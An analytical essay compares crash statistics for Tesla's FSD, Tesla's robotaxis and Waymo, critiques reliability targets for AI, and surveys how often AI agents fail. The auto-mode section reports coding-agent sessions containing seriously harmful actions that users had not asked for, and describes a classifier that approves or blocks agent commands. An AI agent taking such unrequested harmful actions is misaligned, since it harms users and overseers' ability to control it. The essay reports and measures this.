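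NHTSA added the $1,000 threshold in the 2025 amendment to filter out many of the cases in which another vehicle bumps a stationary car (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The amendment also ended duplicate reports of the same crash by several companies, and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. A company's count could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in its driving. Tesla's whole robotaxi record comes after the change, while the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study all came before it.

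The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the required reports alone, as Scanlon and colleagues point out. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox since 2021, and 43 from Tesla's robotaxis. Those totals mostly reflect how much each fleet has driven. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of safety defects, and for that purpose a single report can justify an investigation, whatever the mileage.

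### FSD against the average driver

Tesla updated its figures for FSD in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, drivers using FSD in North America covered 9.48 billion miles in twelve months and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag or other restraint deployed.

| | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
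| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,000 | 1,761,000 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,000 | 685,000 |
| Older Tesla driven manually, without them | 846,000 | 285,000 |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,000 | 225,000 |

Tesla advertises the ninefold gap between the first and last rows. Part of the gap comes from where people use FSD. Motorhead reports that 42% of FSD miles in the October report were off the highway, leaving 58% on highways, where crashes are rarer. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) quotes Tesla's earlier estimates that the US average was one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. At those rates, an average driver with FSD's mix of roads would have one major collision about every 820,000 miles instead of every 660,000, and the gap would shrink to about sevenfold.

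Even that correction relies on Tesla's own data, because the federal data have no comparable split by road type. Tesla takes the ratio between highway and other crashes from its own manually driven cars and applies it to the whole country. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions by assuming that all drivers have as many minor collisions per major one as Tesla drivers do. Koopman adds that Tesla's definition of a highway is unclear. This matters because rural state highways can have several times the death rate of interstates.

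Tesla also counts different crashes for its own cars than for the US average. It counts its own cars when a restraint deploys, but its US average includes every vehicle in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash that set off no airbag, so the US average is too high for a fair comparison. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal note that federal data include a separate airbag category, which Tesla could have used. They drew on a Reuters investigation that consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that the investigation found Tesla's figures inflated by a factor of three.

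Vehicle age further skews the comparison in FSD's favor. The average American car is more than 12 years old and often lacks automatic emergency braking, which helps a Tesla even when FSD is off. A fairer comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have the same safety features, which Tesla calls the most direct comparison. It removes most of the problem with vehicle age and all of the problem with towed cars. FSD has a third as many major collisions per mile as those manually driven Teslas.

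That threefold gap could still come from differences between the trips. Drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and Koopman suspects they use it for easier miles. He mentions reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is hard for people too. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers, or live near better roads. In the November 2025 figures that Koopman examined, the gap on highways alone was 1.8-fold. Tesla's European figures look better, though drivers there also choose when to use FSD. According to EVWire (2026), cars using FSD had no highway collisions in 26 million miles, compared with the between eight and nine expected at the rate of manually driven Teslas.

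Critics also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, swerves and hits another car eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. But this rule probably explains only a small part of the gap between the crash rates for FSD and manual driving. Teslas are driven manually for about 30 billion miles a year, and more than 2,000 of the crashes in those miles would have to be reattributed to FSD to make the rates equal. That is more than all the major collisions Tesla now attributes to FSD. Some crashes may also be missing from the data because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, but this can happen with FSD on or off.

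Koopman concludes that the report provides no useful information about FSD's safety in practice. The figure of nine is certainly wrong as a measure of what FSD adds. It is unknown whether any of the three would remain if similar drivers were compared on similar trips, though Tesla has the data to find out.

### Estimating the robotaxis' mileage

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, the system then qualified as automated driving, so Tesla had to report even minor crashes. ArenaEV counted four crashes in the first 250,000 miles.

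Tesla's robotaxis had been in nine crashes by the end of November 2025. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* took a figure of roughly 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's quarterly results and calculated one crash every 55,000 miles. Fortune (2026) put the mileage through the same month at 700,000. It then estimated 800,000 miles and counted 14 crashes by mid-January, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers, or eight times as often by another standard.

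The choice of human crash rate affects the comparison even more than the choice of mileage. The table compares the rates from dividing the same nine crashes by each of the two mileages with four human crash rates.

| Human crash rate used | Excess if Tesla drove 500,000 miles | Excess if it drove 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 9.0 times | 6.4 times |
| One vehicle in a police-reported crash per 300,000 miles | 5.4 times | 3.9 times |
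| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla's estimate) | 4.1 times | 2.9 times |
| One crash of any kind per 200,000 miles (rough estimate) | 3.6 times | 2.6 times |

The same nine crashes can therefore give an excess of three, six or nine times, depending on the comparison. The first row is the worst comparison because its human figure is based on crashes and its Tesla figure on crashed vehicles. The second row corrects this by using the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

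Nine crashes is also a small sample, so the crash rate is uncertain as well as the mileage. dreeves, an analyst who compares the robotaxi companies online, accounts for both by combining the lowest mileage with the highest plausible crash rate, and the highest mileage with the lowest. For these nine crashes, this method gives a range of one crash per 30,000 miles to one per 157,000. Compared with one per 200,000 miles in the last row, the rate could be 1.3 to 6.6 times as high.

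None of these rows compares the same kinds of crash. Electrek's list includes a robotaxi that hit an animal, one that reversed into something at 6 mph and one that hit a fixed object in a parking lot. Drivers seldom call the police about such crashes. Tesla's own estimate of minor collisions, which Fortune used, counts a collision in which no airbag deploys only if the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 150 milliseconds, according to Tesla Mag. Many of the robotaxi crashes would probably fall short of that.

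### The newest counts and Tesla's reply

Tesla began removing the employees from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July it announced that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without them and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counted about six reportable crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars by the end of June. Even if "notable" means that somebody was hurt, the claim is little evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for its own cities, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have 1.4 injury crashes on average in 380,000 miles, and would have none about a quarter of the time.

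Of the 43 robotaxi crashes reported through September 2026, 19 happened with an employee aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes went from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the crash rate per mile seems to have fallen, judging by the mileage Tesla has announced. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the fleet had passed a million driverless miles by 3 September, and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month. That makes roughly nine crashes in the first 400,000 miles, nine in the next 600,000 and six in the last million. The dates don't match exactly and late reports may add to September's total, but these figures conflict with Motorhead's argument that driverless crashes grew faster than the miles.

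Over the whole period, Tesla's robotaxis had 24 crashes in two million miles, or 12 per million. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 per million in the IIHS study, counting crashes of any severity, under the older rule that included more minor bumps. Tesla's robotaxis therefore probably crash more often per mile than Waymo's did, although some of the difference may come from scrapes in parking lots, since the study left out incidents off public roads.

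A comparison with human drivers needs the same sorting, and nobody seems to have published one for Tesla. The IIHS researchers put the human rate in Austin at 3.48 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or about seven over two million miles. Tesla's robotaxis therefore did worse than Austin's drivers only if more than about seven of their 24 crashes were police-reportable. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), relaying Electrek, gives a median speed of 1 mph before impact across all 43 crashes and a maximum of 29 mph. The low median suggests that many crashes were minor, but a stopped robotaxi can also be hit hard.

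Tesla published its own comparison in October. As Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) describes it, the driverless fleet covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October, with these results:

| | Tesla's robotaxis | Tesla's estimate for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 9.1 |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 |
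| Crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 |

The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet that hit them as often as human drivers do would have a 59% chance of recording no such crashes. The zero for airbag deployments is stronger evidence, because a fleet that matched the human rate would have only a 2% chance of recording none.

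The injury figure includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla mentions leaving out a crash in which a vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. The human estimate of 9.1 works out to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, which is higher than the rates Waymo uses for human drivers in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo's rates include crashes where the driver was hit, so Tesla has probably applied the first-contact restriction to its robotaxis but not to human drivers.

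With the excluded crash counted, Tesla has one crash against an expected 9.1, which is still a good result. If the human rate were as low as Phoenix's, we would expect about six, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have one or none only 2% of the time. The evidence suggests that Tesla's robotaxis often scrape things but injure people less often than human drivers do, on mostly slow streets and with remote staff who can take control.

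The October figures also leave out the period with employees aboard, when there were two injury crashes, and they leave out Tesla's test cars. Tesla tests its Cybercab, a two-seater built as a robotaxi, in other cities with a human driver at the wheel, and files those crashes under Level 2. UA.News lists four such crashes in September, two with minor injuries. Tesla has withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential, a treatment the order allows companies to request.

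### Crediting the system with its supervisor's work

Like any supervised system's error rate, the figure of one major collision per 6 million miles measures FSD and its driver together. If drivers catch nine in ten of the mistakes that would cause such a collision, FSD alone would have one every 600,000 miles, or every 60,000 miles if they catch 99 in 100. Drivers also cause some crashes, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure their attention either.

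To separate the two, someone has to count the driver's corrections. California tried this by requiring companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report their miles and their disengagements, which were the times the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. People then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, but the figures weren't comparable, because each company decided for itself which takeovers safety required. Suppose two companies run identical software on identical streets. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely. The first will report many more disengagements and may well have fewer crashes. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty roads.

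Tesla barely appears in those reports. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) lists 562 test miles for Tesla in California since 2016, compared with more than 13 million for Waymo before it got its commercial permit. Miles that owners drive with FSD evidently don't count as testing, so owners' corrections to the system go unreported.

A car with nobody at the wheel can't disengage in this sense. The nearest equivalent is a request for remote help, which Waymo's cars in California make about once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard's figures. Tesla's remote staff can also drive the car. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 2026, and none in the reports from Waymo and Zoox. Tesla told NHTSA in all five cases that its automated system was engaged. It includes such crashes in its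 robotaxi safety report, which is fair to riders because the service they use combines the car and the remote operator. But those crashes reveal little about the software, except that in four of the five the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over.

Tesla's robotaxis had about 17 crashes per million miles with employees aboard, based on Fortune's mileage, and 12 without them. Electrek had argued that the early crash rate was worse than it looked because the employees were there to prevent crashes, which implies that the rate should have risen sharply once they left. They may still have prevented many crashes, because the lower rate could reflect changes Tesla made to its software in the meantime and its choice of when and where to remove them.

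### Proposals to require mileage

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that the IIHS has asked NHTSA to make every company disclose its mileage, and that Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. Waymo already publishes its mileage, so it has little to lose. Markey and Blumenthal want companies to report miles, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the data behind any public safety claim. They also want companies to report incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools. The crash reports don't include these alleged violations because nobody was hit.

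A single national mileage figure for each company wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison with human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco that began testing in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the expected human crash rate on its routes was more than 30% above that average. They propose that companies publish mileage by small map area, as Waymo does, because this is detailed enough for comparison with human driving but doesn't expose individual trips.

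In May 2026, NHTSA turned down requests to expand the order. It said many of the proposed changes would add to companies' reporting burden, which it currently estimates at 19,208 hours a year, or require costly changes to NHTSA's own system. That is a reasonable objection to requiring reports of near misses, which companies would have to define and find, but a much weaker one to requiring robotaxi mileage, which they already record. Tesla shows its robotaxi mileage on a live counter and breaks it down by city. Mileage for driver-assistance systems could be harder to get from manufacturers whose cars send back less data than Tesla's.

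The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, has proposed a national data repository as part of a wider federal policy framework, but the legislation has stalled in Congress. The current order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation and says the public may be able to comment on its scope if the agency publishes a draft.

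## Using road deaths to set a reliability target for AI

People also use driving statistics to judge AI at tasks other than driving. In June 2022 Alyssa Vance, who had worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs, asked why self-driving cars seemed "stuck in perpetual beta mode" while image and text models were improving so fast. She argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) that researchers judged models by their average performance, while a self-driving car has to match people's worst-case performance, meaning how rarely they make a disastrous mistake.

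### The estimate

The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, so there are 100 million × 100 = 10 billion decisions for every death. If each death comes from one wrong decision, drivers have ten nines of reliability per decision. (She wrote 99.999999999%, which has eleven. Her percentages for airline pilots and for soldiers firing guns also have one nine too many, but the slip makes no difference to her argument.)

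She compared this with the best image classifiers of the time, which correctly identified about 99.9% of handwritten digits on a standard test called MNIST, and with text generators that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had made 99.997% reliable. She concluded that drivers were "around five orders of magnitude better than a very good deep learning model". That fits Redwood's models, which failed about once in 33,000 times, or 300,000 times as often as drivers. The digit classifiers failed ten million times as often as drivers, a difference of seven orders of magnitude.

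These comparisons are out of date. The models are more than four years old, and Vance's example of slow progress was Google's self-driving project, which hadn't deployed at large scale after thirteen years. That project became Waymo, which has since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Her point about testing has held up better. MNIST's test set has only 10,000 images, so by the rule of three even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Demonstrating ten nines of reliability would take about 30 billion decisions without a fatal error. At 100 decisions per mile, that is 300 million miles, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated directly from the death rate.

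### Changing the assumptions

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and it isn't clear what should count as a decision. At 30 mph a mile takes two minutes, so 100 decisions per mile is one every 1.2 seconds. Counting only choices such as whether to turn or change lanes might give one per mile, while counting every small movement of the wheel and pedals might give 1,000.

Vance also chose death as the error, though she could have chosen a less severe outcome. The table varies both assumptions. Its injury rates are the human benchmarks for Phoenix that Waymo published with its data to March 2026. Its rate for police-reportable crashes comes from Teoh and colleagues.

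| Error | Rate per million miles | At 1 decision per mile | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.12 | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 830 million | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| Any injury | 2.03 | 1 in 490,000 | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 490 million |
| Police-reportable crash | 4.06 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 250 million |

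If human drivers make 100 decisions per mile, they fail between once in 10 billion decisions and once in 25 million, depending on which failure we count. The range across the whole table is about 400,000-fold, wider than the gap Vance set out to measure between drivers and Redwood's models. San Francisco's drivers had 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in the same release, so a target based on them would be 3.6 times as lenient as one based on Phoenix's drivers.

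Vance called her numbers rough but was confident that "whichever way you do the math" people would come out many orders of magnitude ahead. Under the most lenient assumptions in the table, drivers are still about 250 times as reliable as a 99.9% classifier, but only about seven times as reliable as Redwood's models, which is less than one order of magnitude. The table also leaves out errors less serious than a crash. A driver who made one harmless slip every ten miles, such as missing an exit, would fail once in 1,000 decisions, the same rate as the digit classifier.

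The number of decisions per mile matters only because Vance was comparing driving with a different task. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 2.03. The human rate was 3.6 times as high however many decisions a mile contains, because converting to crashes per decision divides both rates by the same number. When a driver is compared with an image classifier, only the driver's rate is divided by that number, so any error in guessing it makes the comparison wrong by the same factor.

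Some of her other estimates have the same weakness. She assumed that a pilot has 100 chances per flight to crash the plane and that a surgeon has 200 chances per operation to kill the patient. Her McDonald's estimate is closer to a useful benchmark because it covers people doing a job that an AI might take over. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day. She assumed that the press runs one story a year about an employee who is racist or offensive to a customer, and that one in ten such incidents makes the news, which gives a rate of about 1 incident per 2.5 billion customers served. If only one in 1,000 makes the news, the rate is 1 in 25 million. A restaurant chain could count its own complaints instead of guessing how many incidents make the news, but no such records exist for decisions per mile.

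### Objections to the estimate

Several replies to Vance's post dispute the idea that one wrong decision leads to a death. One commenter, ArthurB, wrote that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile and can easily correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. Another, avturchin, recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. At 30 mph and 100 decisions per mile, a driver who erred that often would get one decision in 300 wrong, a higher error rate than the digit classifier's.

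Such a driver could still kill very rarely. Suppose that a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong and fails to correct one in 1,000 of those errors. Suppose also that one uncorrected error in 25 ends in a crash, because the lane is usually wide enough or somebody else brakes, and that one crash in 400 kills someone. Multiplying these rates gives one fatal error per 10 billion decisions. They also imply four crashes per million miles, which is about the real rate. The first three rates are invented, but they show how drivers who get 99.9% of decisions right could achieve Vance's ten nines.

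Another commenter pointed out that road and vehicle engineers deserve some of the credit for those ten nines. One reply gave the example of joystick steering, which was more precise than a wheel in testing but led to more crashes because drivers could too easily give an extreme input by accident. Another reply noted that surgery was much deadlier until people improved the tools, procedures and training. There may also be a selection effect, because tasks that people couldn't do reliably wouldn't exist, or would exist in a less demanding form.

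A commenter called JBlack replied that the source of the reliability doesn't matter, because if people can use the procedures that make surgery safe and an AI can't, people are still the better surgeons. That is a good argument about whether to replace people, but it doesn't justify ten nines as a target for a model, because crash barriers and seat belts account for part of that figure. Backups and an undo button might protect an office agent in a similar way, or it might work somewhere that has neither.

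The writer gwern objected that 99.9% on MNIST is "pretty much 100%", since some of the test images are hopelessly ambiguous or mislabelled. Vance replied that 99.9% is effectively perfect for some tasks but far too low for others, such as operating heavy machinery, and that researchers had designed most models and tests for the first kind. Her reply fairly defends her argument about testing, but it doesn't make the two error rates comparable.

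Ivan Vendrov explained why error rates for driving and digit classification aren't directly comparable. A driver who sees something puzzling ahead can slow down, while a classifier normally has to name a digit. He guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines of reliability on MNIST if they could answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% of images, though a test of 10,000 images is too small to confirm this. Waymo's robotaxis in California can stop for remote help, and do so about once every 200 miles. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, that is one "I don't know" in 20,000 decisions.

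gwern also asked why Vance left out murders and suicides, which kill people just as surely as accidents do. She answered that deliberate harm is more like misalignment, an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, than like error. She then estimated how rarely people kill themselves on impulse by treating every waking minute as a decision, and another commenter objected that people don't face that choice every minute. The problem is the same as with decisions per mile: a large enough invented denominator makes almost anything look reliable.

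The last dispute was about which drivers to count. ArthurB wanted a car to match a rested, attentive driver instead of the average one. Douglas_Knight agreed that the median driver is much better than the mean, but said the mean is the right comparison if robots replace all drivers. If they replace only taxi drivers, the right comparison is the average taxi driver, who probably isn't drunk. Vance's post had already listed drunk drivers among the details that wouldn't change her conclusion, and she was right. If drunk or distracted driving made up a tenth of all miles and caused half the deaths, the remaining drivers would have one death per 18 billion decisions instead of 10 billion, a small change compared with the effect of the other assumptions.

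### The march of nines

Vance wrote that each additional nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made the same claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and called it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and in his experience every further nine takes the same amount of work. After a faultless Waymo ride in about 2014, he thought the technology was very close. He thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

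If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, c, the failure rate after an amount of work w is 10^(−w/c). A system that fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts will fail 10 times after one more round of c, once after two rounds, and 0.1 times after three. With the same effort, the first round removes 90 failures and the third removes 0.9, so a system can look nearly finished in a demonstration when most of the work is still to come.

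Karpathy applies this growth path to software agents, and a growth path depends less on the choice of unit than a fixed target does. At low failure rates, a tenfold cut adds about one nine whether we count per mile, per trip or per decision. The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is weak because it is an engineer's impression rather than a measurement. According to the Los Angeles Times' figures, Waymo's crash rate fell enough between 2023 and 2026 to add roughly one nine, but some of that drop came from NHTSA's higher reporting threshold, and the figures don't show how much work it took.

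Patel objected that people often say self-driving took so long because failures can do so much harm. He said a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years, and a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. Karpathy thought that serious software carries similar risks, since a security hole can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

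A "mistake" every 400,000 miles must mean a crash, because the rate falls between those for injuries and police-reportable crashes in the table above. The counterpart for a coding agent would be something like breaking an important system, while an ordinary bug is closer to drifting out of a lane. Patel's figures of 400,000 miles and seven years also match only for someone who drives for a living. At 30 mph, 400,000 miles takes about 13,300 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. An agent running day and night would work that many hours in 18 months, and 1,000 copies would do it between them in 13 hours. A company running 1,000 agents that met this standard would have a serious failure almost twice a day. Patel made a similar point, that the seven years would be much shorter in calendar time because agents produce code constantly.

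He also suggested that carmakers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which AI models now have from the start. Putting an agent to work in a new field might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already provide that much, but he accepted that software spreads far more easily than anything physical. If Patel is right, agents start with more nines or need less work for each, and the time that cars took is a poor guide to how long agents will take. The march of nines would still be a good reason to distrust demonstrations.

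### Whether beating people is enough

A Semafor column about a cat that a Waymo allegedly ran over argues that Waymo's cars drive astonishingly well compared with people, but that the public demands more of them and of AI assistants. It says people accept occasional mistakes from a human assistant but would drop an AI that bought them a ticket to Istanbul instead of Miami. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state road-safety offices, similarly complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

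This standard transfers poorly to an assistant. Pedestrians share the risk of a robotaxi without choosing it, while the user of a booking assistant bears most of the harm from its mistakes and can weigh that against the benefit. If the assistant saves $10 of time per booking and a wrong ticket costs $500, it is worth using as long as it gets more than 98% of bookings right, which is far from perfect. Programmers already accept imperfect agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent begin with permission checks switched off.

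Semafor also warned that Waymo could be shut down if it was responsible for a single death. That warning is still untested, but California's freeway ban shows that regulators look at more than the crash rate.

The column includes a counter-argument from a 2017 RAND report, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting for better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That argument depends on people being harmed during the wait. It might apply to an AI that reads scans in a hospital with too few doctors, but it hardly applies to one that books flights.

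### Disengagements and automatic approval

For coding agents, the counterpart of miles per disengagement is the time an agent works before a programmer steps in. This measure would have the same flaw as in cars, because it depends on the person watching as well as on the agent. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, and each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If programmers stepped in only for such commands, the time between interventions would more than triple during a long session even if the agent did not improve.

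In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode a classifier, instead of the programmer, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Hightower (2026) wrote in *Claude Code* that, according to the data, many drivers are wrong to think they are safer than full self-driving, and that auto mode is likewise much safer than a developer's approval.

Hightower takes the finding that machines drive better than people and applies it to auto mode. If he means Tesla's FSD, the claim about driving is unsupported, because Tesla's figures cover the system together with a driver who is watching it. Waymo's driverless cars would be a closer comparison, because auto mode removes the person from most approvals.

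The coding half has better support because auto mode and the testers faced the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, and the testers blocked 13.6%. Exposure and severity therefore match exactly, which isn't possible when comparing crash records. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at risk. We also can't tell from a catch rate how often harm occurs. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, then for every million commands, about 86 dangerous ones get past the testers and 11 get past auto mode. If one in a million is dangerous, both numbers are a hundred times smaller.

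Among real-world sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, just as Tesla drivers choose when to turn on FSD. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give a rate of harm across all sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

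### Kinds of failure

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that self-driving cars and language models both make statistical guesses, and that both go wrong when the world doesn't match their training data. In March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser readings. In another case, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote-operations center and caused a large traffic jam.

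Her comparison of rates is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than people did, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The kinds of failure she describes apply better to office agents, because they come from how the systems work. An office agent can also meet a case unlike its training data, and many agents can lose the same connection at once. Engineers can use her examples to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often an agent will fail.

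## Error rates of AI agents in tests

Researchers can measure how often AI agents fail by giving them tasks with checkable outcomes. They can count failures per action, per task or per hour of work, and this choice affects the error rate as much as the assumed number of decisions per mile does for driving. With agents, however, researchers don't have to guess the denominator, because they can log every action and run the same task again.

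### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100), so its error rate is 1% per step but 63% per task. It would need to get 99.3% of its steps right to complete half of these tasks, and 99.99% to complete 99% of them.

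Agents can also notice a mistake and fix it, for instance when a program they just wrote won't run. The table shows how much this helps an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

| Share of mistakes the agent fixes | Mistakes left in place | 100-step tasks completed | 1,000-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 step in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
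| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

In this calculation, correcting 90% of mistakes helps as much as making 90% fewer. Real agents may do worse than the table shows, because one mistake can make later ones more likely, as when an agent misreads an instruction and bases later steps on the misreading. The error rate per step is a poor guide to how often an agent finishes its work unless testers also measure how well it recovers from mistakes. Most testers count completed tasks instead of errors per step.

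### METR's time horizon

The share of tasks an agent completes means little if the tasks range from a minute's work to a day's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the length of task an agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated how long skilled people needed for 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how often each agent completed them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent is expected to complete in 50% of attempts.

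METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. The people are contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average, and the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks METR relies on an expert's estimate instead. Each agent gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

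P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The hours here are the time a person would need to do the same work. Agents are typically several times faster, so an agent that works five times as fast as a person and fails once per ten human hours fails once every two hours that it runs.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons in the original paper. It doesn't publish horizons for higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and METR says that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. A company that needs an agent to be right 99 times in 100 has to extrapolate from the results at 50% and 80%.

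### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to extrapolate. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon h as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and fixes none of its mistakes follows the same curve, with a half-life of 69 steps.

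The formula also predicts horizons at other success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. We can test the first prediction against METR's measured 80% horizons. The table gives figures for three models that METR measured on its original set of tasks. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are those Ord used, the GPT-5 figures are quoted from METR in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures are from METR.

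| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction was close for the oldest model but more than three times too high for the newest. These estimates are noisy, so one miss might mean little, but all three were too high. The agents did worse on short tasks than their performance on long ones would suggest.

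Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), which engineers use for parts that wear out. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's formula. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this finding and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

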